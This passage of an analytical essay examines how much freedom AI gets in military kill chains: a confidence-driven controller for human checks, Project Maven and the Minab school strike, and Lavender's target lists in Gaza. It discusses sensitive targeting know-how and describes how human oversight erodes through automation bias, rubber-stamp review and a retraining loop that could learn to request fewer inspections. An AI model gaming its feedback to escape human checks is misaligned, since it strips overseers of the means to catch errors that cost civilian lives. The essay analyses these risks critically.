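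Oddly, when the tolerance is 33, the classifier's confidence can rise from fully "moderate" to fully "high" without changing the level of human checking. The total falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and both totals count as moderate. But if the confidence is fully "high" and the commander raises the tolerance slightly above 33, the total drops below 0.25 and the target loses both conditional checks.

The fuzzy categories smooth the inputs, but the final cut-offs still make the required level of checking change abruptly. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe the same problem with a light that is green above 50% and red otherwise, and flickers when the value hovers around 50. Abrupt changes matter little for a single photograph, but if software updates the confidence every second while it tracks a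 vehicle, the required checks could keep changing. One remedy is hysteresis, a different cut-off for each direction. For example, the controller could switch to minimum involvement when the total falls below 0.20 and return to moderate only when it rises above 0.30.

### One knob for several kinds of risk

The commander's knob can reduce human checking while the uncertainty stays the same. If the commander turns it from 33 to fully "high", human involvement for the target with a confidence of 66 drops from moderate to minimum under the assumed rules, even though the image is no clearer.

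Less checking can still be right under the delegation test, which also counts the harm from delay. A unit that the enemy is about to overrun may lose more by waiting than by firing at the wrong vehicle. But one knob has to represent both the harm from delay and the harm from a mistake, and these can rise together. In the earlier village example, the human check prevented 7.5 units of harm and the delay caused 0.2. Suppose a unit beside the village is in danger and the harm from delay rises to 3. The check is still worthwhile, but a commander who thinks mainly of the danger to the unit will turn the knob up, which may remove the check.

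The setting also applies to every target until somebody changes it. A setting chosen for an empty stretch of road stays in force when a bus stops beside one of the vehicles.

Another weakness is that the worked version uses the AI's confidence in its classification to set the checks for later stages of the kill chain too, although the controller is supposed to use the AI's confidence at each stage. A sharp image of a launcher beside a farmhouse would produce high confidence. With the knob at moderate or high, software alone would then choose the weapon and estimate the danger to the family inside, even though a clear view of the launcher doesn't make that estimate more reliable.

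Lowrance and colleagues say that designers can add inputs, such as the choice of weapon and the likelihood of harming civilians or friendly forces. Each extra input with three categories triples the number of rules, so three such inputs need 27 rules and four need 81, and somebody has to justify each one.

The designers accept looser checks early on partly because an officer always makes the final decision. But if an officer spent two minutes on each of 3,000 targets in a day, the final reviews would take 100 hours, so at least five officers would have to be on duty at all times. Lowrance and colleagues propose authorizing several officers to approve attacks and letting busy cells pass targets to others responsible for the same area. This would shorten the queue, although an officer who takes over another cell's target may know less about the village. If officers instead save time by trusting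 what the screen shows, automation bias weakens the one check that the controller never removes.

The 2022 paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how large these problems are. It leaves testing to future work, including a test of whether an adjustable risk setting would make users trust the system more. A trial would also need to measure how many wrong labels pass at each level and how much time the controller saves.

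### Confident and wrong

The controller relaxes the checks when confidence is high, so it is safe only if the classifier's confidence falls when the input is unfamiliar. Stadelmann and colleagues explain why this may not happen. They fit a curve through eleven points scattered along a parabola. Where the points are close together, the curve stays near the parabola. In a wide gap between two points, no data constrain the curve, and a flexible neural network could swing up and down wildly while still returning a value for every position in the gap.

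An image classifier likewise returns a label and a score for any image. If it processes an image of a snow-covered stack of logs, unlike anything in its training images, and computes raw numbers of 8 for "launcher", 2 for "tank" and 0 for "cargo truck", the softmax score for "launcher" is 0.997.

In a hypothetical case, the classifier gives 100 vehicles a confidence of 95 in summer and labels 95 of them correctly. In winter, it gives another 100 vehicles the same confidence but labels only 70 correctly. With the knob at moderate or high, the controller assigns minimum involvement to all 200, so the number of wrong labels that reach the final officer without an earlier human check rises from five in summer to 30 in winter.

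The controller could even loosen the checks as the labels get worse. If the winter background raised the confidence from 66 to 95 while the knob stayed at moderate, the vehicles would move from moderate to minimum human involvement, and the first analyst would drop out.

Besides retraining the classifier, Lowrance and colleagues want commanders to learn how it performs in similar conditions. However, the two-input controller can use this knowledge only through the risk knob. A separate input could record whether anyone has tested the classifier in this terrain and season, and the controller could require maximum human involvement if nobody has.

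Stadelmann and colleagues mention that software can also estimate its own uncertainty with methods such as an ensemble, a group of models whose answers engineers combine or compare. The models tend to agree on familiar images, and disagreement can be a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. The software could then abstain, withholding a label and passing the image to a person. But models that all learned from the same summer photographs may make the same mistake. Stadelmann and colleagues add that such methods often need much more computing power and expertise, that many existing systems don't have these methods, and that a model can still be wrong with high confidence.

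Larwood and colleagues similarly describe the techniques for quantifying uncertainty as "routinely absent from AI systems". They suggest an alert when a system approaches the edge of the conditions it was built for, but caution that this edge may be hard to detect. Engineers can also add a safety margin by designing the system for a wider range of conditions than they expect it to meet. How to check that the stated range is right remains an open research question.

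As a simpler safeguard, analysts could inspect a random sample of the vehicles that the controller has let through with minimum involvement. This check does not depend on the machine's own estimate. Suppose the unit samples thirty vehicles and the normal error rate is 4%, so that it expects about one wrong label. If it treats four or more wrong labels as a warning, it will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the error rate has risen to 20%, the sample will trigger the warning in about 88% of cases, provided that the analysts recognise the errors. Thirty extra checks would be a small burden in a day with thousands of targets.

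Random checks would also correct a bias in the data used for retraining. Lowrance and colleagues suggest storing images labeled with moderate confidence for possible use in training, and adding false alarms that people find. People are less likely to find mistakes the software made with high confidence, because fewer people check those labels. The same bias would affect the designers' proposed future version, in which reinforcement learning would replace the fuzzy rules and the software would learn from whether a person had to correct its past decisions. A wrong label that nobody inspected would look like a success, so the software could learn to ask for fewer inspections.

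### Fixing the machine's role in advance

A unit can decide the machine's role at each step before any target appears, instead of relying on a confidence score. Two student projects at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, took this approach to air and missile defence.

Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, divided the kill chain into 17 steps. For each step, they rated the likelihood and the consequences of an error from 1 to 5, then converted the ratings into a level on the ten-level automation scale. Collecting sensor data received level 10, full automation. Classifying the target received level 7, at which the software acts and then informs a person, and attacking it received level 5, at which a person must approve. The two riskiest steps, choosing how to attack and checking whether friendly forces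 were too close, received level 3, at which software narrows the options and a person chooses.

Unlike the controller's confidence score, these ratings account for the harm an error would cause and allow different levels of automation at different steps. The team then simulated whether the defence could finish in time. Against a missile that left about 9.7 minutes, the defence failed in all 1,000 runs at first, then succeeded in all 1,000 after the team raised the automation of six steps. Those six included the two riskiest steps, which rose to at least level 6, where the machine no longer waits for approval. Against a missile that left 1.5 minutes, the defence succeeded in only 835 runs even with every step fully automated.

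These results don't measure accuracy. The simulation assumed that sensors always detected the threat and weapons always destroyed it. Each run contained a single real threat, so the defenders could not attack a friendly or civilian aircraft by mistake. The team also assumed the speed of human decisions. They divided the 58.65 minutes available against the slowest threat among the 17 steps, which gave people about 3.45 minutes for each decision. Unsurprisingly, people working without AI beat that threat. Jones and colleagues recommend collecting real decision times.

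The project also rated the uncertainty of each step, and found it low for 13 and mild for four. But a single rating per step doesn't reflect large differences between targets. Jones and colleagues point out that fast missiles are easier to identify than slower aircraft, which defenders can confuse with commercial ones, yet the step "classify target" has the same rating for both.

Burns, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions*, divided the kill chain into 28 functions and scored how well eight AI methods suited each one. The scores depend on what kind of output the function needs, what kind of training data is available, whether people need an explanation of the result, and how many inputs the method has to handle. A method gains a point for a good fit and loses one for a poor fit. None of these criteria concerns uncertainty,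 and the project did not measure error rates.

The project assumed that identifying a target would involve one to nine inputs and require an explanation. Logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method that people can inspect, scored 4. Neural networks scored 2 because they are hard to explain. The assumptions might suit a radar contact described by its speed, height and a few other measurements, but an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Under the project's scoring, more than a hundred inputs would take two points from logistic regression and none from neural networks, so the two would tie. The low scores that Burns and colleagues give neural networks therefore don't show that the networks would be a poor choice for recognising vehicles in photographs, which is what the controller's classifier has to do.

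Another score shows the limits of matching methods to functions on paper. Association, which produces if-then rules, was the top method for verifying the rules of engagement, with the full 4 points. But association learns its rules from patterns in data. People write the rules of engagement, so software that checks an attack against them only needs to apply them correctly.

Advance planning makes the division of work predictable, so people can train for their part and testers know which arrangement to test. But it can't respond to an unclear image or a bus that has just arrived. The two approaches could work together if the advance plan set a minimum amount of checking for each step and the controller could only add to it. The commander then couldn't remove the check on civilian harm by raising a general risk setting. The added checking would take time, and in the simulation by Jones and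 colleagues, the missile got through because the cautious settings took too long.

### Attaching uncertainty to the data

Reed's proposed standard would give a controller more information than a single classifier score. The uncertainty metadata would start at the sensor, and systems without AI would also supply it because their output may later feed into an AI model.

When software combines several measurements, it would calculate the uncertainty of the result. Reed writes the general relationship as

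*y* ± *u*(*y*) = *f*(*x*₁ ± *u*₁, *x*₂ ± *u*₂, …, *x*ₙ ± *u*ₙ)

Here each *x* is an input, each *u* is its uncertainty, and *f* is the calculation that produces the result *y*. When the uncertainties are small and independent, the standard method is to multiply each uncertainty by how strongly the result depends on that input, square these products, add them and take the square root.

Suppose a drone estimates the position of a launcher three kilometres away. The drone's location is uncertain by 5 metres and the map by 10. The camera angle is uncertain by half a degree, or about 26 metres at that distance. The combined uncertainty is √(5² + 10² + 26²), or about 28 metres. A perfect map would reduce it only to about 27, so the unit should try to reduce the uncertainty in the camera angle first. Reed expects tracing uncertainty in this way to show users and developers which component contributes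 most to it.

Labels need a different calculation, because a label such as "launcher" is either right or wrong, not off by a few metres. In Reed's example of drone video, the commander needs to know whether the sensor is accurate, the video is free of tampering, and the intelligence about where to look was sound. If these conditions are independent and have probabilities of 95%, 99% and 90%, the chance that all three hold is about 85%. The classifier's score doesn't measure any of them. Somebody still has to supply the probabilities, and the chance of tampering depends on what the enemy decides to do.

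Reed would tie the required certainty to the action. In an example about tracking objects in space, software may update the official catalogue by itself if its identification of an object is more than 95% certain. Between 75% and 95%, it may look for a match of more than 75% certainty in intercepted signals, or send the case to a person. The limit could be stricter for more serious actions. This would avoid the controller's practice of using confidence in one step to reduce checks at another.

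The thresholds still need care, because a match that barely qualified would leave the identification below the 95% limit for an automatic update. Starting from even odds, two independent sources that are each 75% certain would each multiply the odds by 3, giving 9 to 1, or 90%.

Reed acknowledges several obstacles. Measuring the uncertainty of real equipment is expensive, and the many accepted statistical methods for estimating it may give different figures. Reed thinks the calculations are probably feasible for engagements involving a wing of aircraft or a battalion, but may take too much computing power for a whole campaign. In very complex systems, the combined uncertainty may be so large that the final number is useless. Uncertainty about a model's basic assumptions is even harder to quantify, and an AI-written estimate of the enemy's intentions may be impossible to score because there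 may be no correct answer to check it against.

People can misread even a good estimate of uncertainty. Reed cites one analysis in which showing uncertainty to operators of unmanned vehicles improved the human-machine team's performance, but also research warning that such displays can create an illusion of control or add to automation bias. People differ in how well they understand probability, and even experts use mental shortcuts. Reed recommends testing each display with the people who will use it, and suggests that officers in combat might do better with intelligence agencies' standard phrases for likelihood than with the figures a data scientist would want.

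## Image recognition in Project Maven

Project Maven put image recognition into everyday military use, whereas the controller and the naval student projects were designs on paper. Its software has wide freedom to detect objects, but people formally retain the decision to attack.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* attributes the project to a shortage of analysts. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed. Satellites produce far more imagery. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imagery company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

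Maven refers to the whole programme, including the computer-vision models that find and label objects. Maven Smart System is the software platform that shows those labels alongside other intelligence and connects the staff who act on them. Its main software contractor is Palantir, a data analytics company.

### What people confirm at each step

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, refined the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reconstructed how it did so from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and from a visit to one exercise. Probasco and CSIS describe roughly this division of work:

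| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches satellite and drone images and draws a box around possible targets | Analysts review the labels |
| Fix and track | Combines images, radar and intercepted signals on one live map | Analysts identify and locate the target |
| Target | Proposes and ranks weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel; passes the request up for approval | Staff choose the target and weapon; the chain of command approves |
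| Engage | Passes the order to the firing unit | A person orders the strike |
| Assess | Shows sensor feeds and stores damage reports | Analysts examine the damage |

People confirm something at every step, but mostly what the software shows them. Without the spot checks that Lowrance and colleagues wanted, the software therefore has more freedom to omit a target than to add one.

The US Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how, in January 2023, the corps detected training vehicles in North Carolina and Nevada and sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. Staff could complete the special review for sensitive targets within two hours. A launcher could drive away in that time, so faster detection alone would not have made every attack succeed.

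According to Probasco, about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pfaff attributes this reduction in staff to dividing mental work differently between people and machines, not just to speed. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Maven, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By those figures, removing all the gathering would shrink a cell of 2,000 to 60, not 20. Cukor's percentages are loose, but the gap suggests that the software also took over some of the analysis, or that the two cells did not do quite the same job.

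The comparison measures efficiency in exercises against practice targets. It doesn't show whether 20 people catch as many mistakes as 2,000. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one. An analyst can probably tell in that time whether a box contains a tank, but not whether a family is sheltering in the next building.

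### One detector in sun and snow

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. As The Kyiv Independent reports them, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Air Force Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data and says Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather and poor visibility in general. The figures circulate without details of the test, such as the number of images, whether soldiers and software saw the same ones, and how well the soldiers did in snow.

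These figures are also old. CSIS says that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer recognition rate. A former director of the project admitted in Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* that still earlier versions of Maven were right a little more than half the time. The human rate is more stable, and an Army general told Breaking Defense that soldiers scanning through a gunsight pick up between 80 and 85% of what is there.

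Even rough figures can show how the weather should change the software's freedom. Suppose that they give the share of tanks that the software flags and that analysts recognise. There are 100 tanks spread evenly through the images, snow doesn't affect the analysts, and the two make unrelated errors. The table shows how many tanks the team would find:

| Method | Clear weather | Snow |
|---|---|---|
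| Analysts search all the images | 84 | 84 |
| Analysts search half of the images | 42 | 42 |
| Analysts search a tenth of the images | 8 | 8 |
| Analysts review only what the software flags | 50 | 25 |

Analysts find more tanks with the software only if the share of images they have time to view is below the software's detection rate, which is 60% in clear weather and 30% in snow. If they have time for a tenth of the images, the software helps in both conditions. If they have time for half, they should use it to select images on a clear day but search for themselves when it snows.

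The example leaves out false alarms, which take up analysts' time, and snow probably makes analysts worse too. A unit could combine the methods by having some analysts review the flags while others search images without any.

The figures might instead give the share of "tank" labels that are right. In that case, 40% of the labels are wrong in clear weather and about 70% in snow. Both error rates are above one in three, the limit for even the emptied training ground in the earlier invented example, so somebody would have to check the label before any attack, whatever the weather.

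When soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also deliberately switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. This is a crude version of the matching rule, since an algorithm is either on or off, but operators could apply it immediately. The developers worked in 90-day cycles, about the length of a season, so soldiers may have to change the software's freedom before the developers can update the software itself.

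Someone has to notice that an algorithm is failing before switching it off. Operators can see false alarms on the screen but not misses, so an algorithm that overlooks most of the tanks in a snowy forest looks much like one working properly over an empty forest. To check for misses, a unit could park some of its own vehicles in the search area and count how many the algorithm finds that day.

### From labeling objects to ranking targets

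The system has grown well beyond image recognition. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, the vendor, claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS extrapolates from that claim to roughly 80,000 users in 2026. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg directed that the system become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

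Palantir has also connected the platform to large language models. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said these models can look for patterns in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that the system ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

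These functions move the software from the find step to the target step, where its output is harder to check. An officer cannot tell from a photograph, for example, whether a bridge matters more than a fuel depot. Also, if a drafted legal justification relies on the same record that put the building on the list, it will repeat any mistake in that record, and a busy officer may treat it as a second opinion.

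The language model may also change. The platform has used Claude, from the AI company Anthropic. During contract talks, Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" or to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move off Claude within six months. CSIS found it unclear which model would replace it. A staff could infer little about a new model from its record of the old one's errors, even if the screen looks the same.

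### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. That day a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*).

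Satellite images show that the school and the base were in one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website.

There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible for the strike, although the Pentagon has not published its findings. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had reached this conclusion, and two officials familiar with the inquiry told The Intercept the same (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). In mid-October, the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing, while sources told The Straits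 Times that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials.

### Old data, skipped checks or too much machine freedom

Old data is the best-supported cause. According to The New York Times, officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, according to a July CNN report summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and did not get through the rest.

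That order makes sense if the main uncertainty is a target's location, since a launcher moves and a building does not. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay accurate. An analyst noticed some of the changes in Minab as early as 2019, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who built the strike list worked from the old entry.

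The allegation about human review is specific but less well established. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some records needed checking again, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. If the account is right, the system showed the uncertainty and commanders overrode the warnings.

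By the delegation test, another look at a fixed site should usually be worth the time. If comparing a target's record with recent satellite images takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Analysts could have done this work before the war. Delaying the attack to do it may still have seemed harmful, because an opening attack depends on surprise, and people and equipment can leave a base once the bombing starts. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

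The role of AI is the least certain part. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The New Indian Express, working from the same investigation, concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it. These accounts could both be true if the software, which ranks entries in a database, recommended the site because the database still listed it as a military facility, and an officer then approved it. Admiral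 Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack.

The reports about warnings are harder to reconcile. CNN reported that commanders disregarded alerts, while Bloomberg reported that staff relied on Maven to produce alerts and took their absence as reassurance. Perhaps commanders saw warnings in another system that staff working in Maven did not see. The unpublished investigation may settle this, but the public evidence does not yet establish how much of the fault lay with the software, the data or the people who approved the strike.

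Nothing in these accounts suggests that a computer-vision model misclassified the school, so that explanation is unlikely. The error was in a record of the building's use, which even a perfect tank detector would not have corrected. The accuracy figures for sun and snow therefore have little bearing on Minab.

If staff did depend on Maven in the way Bloomberg's sources describe, the software had a freedom that nobody had formally given it. A commander who looked up its permissions would have found that people approve every target, but when the software gave no warning about a record's age, staff would have taken that to mean the age had been checked. How much freedom a machine has at a step depends partly on what staff believe it is doing for them.

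The legal criticism doesn't depend on how much AI was involved. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A fact-finding mission reporting to the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

The assess step also appears to have stalled. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts finished the first two stages of damage assessment within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts usually review all the relevant intelligence. One official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned, although it might have helped commanders still choosing targets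 in Iran avoid the same mistake.

Since the strike, Palantir has built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. Central Command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compared an old record with recent images might well have flagged the wall and the play area in Minab. But it could also give staff a better excuse to treat an unflagged record as safe. Exercises with planted outdated records would show how large both effects are.

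## Naming people as targets in Gaza

The record behind the Minab strike described a building, and a recent satellite image could have corrected it. When software identifies a person as a likely member of an armed group, there may be no image or document that shows whether the software is right. The best-known software of this kind is Lavender, which Israeli military intelligence used in the Gaza war that began in October 2023.

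Most of what the public knows about how officers used Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published that April with its sister site Local Call. It draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war, and identifies them by an initial at most. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared these accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage does not independently confirm them.

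### From a score to a list

According to the officers, Lavender scored almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned the characteristics of known members and looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics for a system of this kind: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The book doesn't mention Lavender, which may have used different ones.

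Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), identifies the technique as positive-unlabeled learning. Engineers who use it have confirmed examples of members but none of non-members, because the rest of the population includes members whom nobody has found. A standard correction divides the share of similar people who are known members by the share of all members who are known:

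probability of membership = *g* / *k*

Suppose that 20 of every 100 people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts are known members, so *g* is 0.2. If the army knows a quarter of all members, *k* is 0.25 and about 80 of the 100 are members. If it knows half of all members, *k* is 0.5 and about 40 are. Nobody can look up *k*, because it depends on how many members remain unknown.

The correction also assumes that the known members are typical of the rest. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Software trained mainly on well-documented members would then have had to identify junior ones, who made up most of its list. It isn't public whether Lavender's engineers made this correction or dealt with the problem in another way.

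Somebody must choose a threshold to turn scores into a list. B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people "at its peak". Staff passed names to tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer when a marked person entered the family home. Other staff then chose a bomb and compared the expected civilian deaths with a limit.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For junior suspects, the only identity check left was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B., who described himself as "a stamp of approval", spent about 20 seconds on each name, usually listening to a voice.

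The officers' accounts are not entirely consistent. One of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior suspects took place only in the first week or two of the war, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks in.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military denies that it worked this way. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. According to the document, an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to attack after an assessment of that particular strike. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports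 that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, likewise call the use of such tools "a very preliminary" part of targeting.

The IDF's account mostly sets out what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did. People can apply strict procedures loosely, so the two accounts overlap less than they seem to. The IDF also devotes much of its rebuttal to denying that software selects targets autonomously, but the officers mainly alleged that people approved the software's selections with hardly any examination.

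Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They say this in a footnote, without discussing the evidence. The two explanations could also both be true, because a commander who accepts a 10% error rate may see little reason to require a longer check.

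### What an error rate of 10% would mean

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The officers' 10% figure comes from an internal check, and *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that it was not independently audited.

The sample size adds some uncertainty. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names on the full list.

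The definition of a correct name could matter more. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked a civil defence worker's name as correct. If 100 of the 900 "correct" names in every thousand belonged to people like this, the error rate under a stricter definition would be 20%, or 7,400 wrong names on the list.

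### Moving the threshold

The 10% also applies only to the threshold that staff tested. In this invented example, the software and its scores stay the same, and only the threshold changes:

| Lowest score on the list | Names | Real members | Wrong names | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,700 | 300 | 3% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 26,500 | 10,500 | 28% |

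A sample taken at a threshold of 80 would show the reported 10% error rate. If officers then lowered the threshold to 70, they would add 17,000 names, half of them wrong. An officer who still relied on the earlier test would expect 3,700 wrong names on the longer list, when there would be 10,500. It is unclear from the investigation which threshold was in use when the sample was taken, or whether anyone repeated the test after a change.

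Like launchers among the vehicles in the earlier example, members are a small part of the population, so even a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of civilians would add about 23,000 names.

B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors kept demanding more targets. With a broader definition of a Hamas operative, he said, the software began to list police officers and civil defence workers. Kuntz's dial would make the software stricter where civilians are at greater risk. By B.'s account, officers moved the threshold according to how many targets they needed, regardless of how sure anyone was about the people on the list.

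### Why membership is harder to judge than a vehicle

Membership of an armed group has a less clear boundary than whether a truck carries launch tubes, which someone can check by inspecting it. One of +972's sources asked whether a man counts as a member if he helps Hamas without pay, or if he used to belong. The IDF's own definition of a lawful target covers members of an organised armed group and people who take a direct part in hostilities. An analyst still has to decide whether a particular neighbour, relative or former member fits that definition, and two careful analysts may disagree even with the same evidence.

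The evidence is also indirect, because much of the data about a suspect describes a phone, whereas a camera records the vehicle itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a phone's usual owner is a member and a 95% chance that the owner is still carrying it. If the two are independent, the chance that the person carrying the phone is both its owner and a member is about 86%. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a Hamas target had given to a son, an older brother or another man. Even if the software was right about the original owner, the bomb would hit the home of whoever had the phone.

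War also changes the data. In 2024, Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications and found methods that could link people to armed groups through shared chats or repeated changes of phone and address, although it could not establish exactly what data Lavender used. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* notes that people also change phones and move repeatedly because they have lost their homes. If a system treats moving house as suspicious, bombing that displaces a whole district can raise the scores of everyone who fled, innocent residents as well as members of armed groups. The attacking army itself causes this distribution shift.

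Mistakes of this kind can go unnoticed because a body does not show whether a man belonged to an armed group, whereas a wreck may show that a supposed launcher was a crane truck. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* (2026), a strongly partisan report by a Turkish broadcaster, relays a later +972 investigation which found that when an attack killed someone the software had marked, the military recorded that person as a terrorist. If that is true, any later test or retraining that used those records would count a wrong name as a success.

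### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

Reviewing the whole list takes very different amounts of work depending on the time for each name. The last column assumes a staff of 50 who do nothing else and work eight hours a day:

| Time per name | Hours for 37,000 names | Time for 50 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | Half a day |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 | 31 days |
| 2 hours | 74,000 | 185 days |

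At 20 minutes per name, about 110 analysts could finish the work in two weeks. A launcher may drive away, but a person's membership rarely changes within the hour, so analysts can do most of the review before anyone starts tracking the suspect. The delay for each name therefore matters little. The army lacks analysts, and it can either find more or shorten the list.

Software makes this shortage worse by suggesting people and buildings as targets faster than people did. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that staff went from producing 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day in the May 2021 operation, with help from Habsora (the Gospel), a system that suggests buildings and other objects. These figures are for targets produced, not attacks. If an army kept up that daily rate for a year with the same number of analysts, each target would get about 1/730 as much of their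 time as before.

One of +972's sources defended the short review by saying that a junior militant did not justify an officer's time. Saving officers' time is a reasonable basis for deciding which names to review first, but a poor reason to attack the people whose names don't get a careful review. A less valuable target justifies a smaller risk of error. The limit on errors in the village example was about 2% for the launcher, and it would be about 0.2% for a target worth a tenth as much. If an army can't spare 20 minutes to check such a name, it has a strong reason not to attack the person.

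### Whether later checks make up for early freedom

Lavender works early in the kill chain, so a later check could still catch its mistakes. If independent review works as the IDF describes and catches nine in ten of the 3,700 wrong names, 370 would remain.

By the officers' account, there were several later checks, but none tested whether the man was a member. Listening to a voice removed women from the list. A tracking program showed whether a marked person, or at least a phone, was in a particular house. Staff then estimated how many civilians might die. A man whom Lavender had named by mistake could therefore pass every check. In the delegation test, the error rate after the check would be almost the same as before it.

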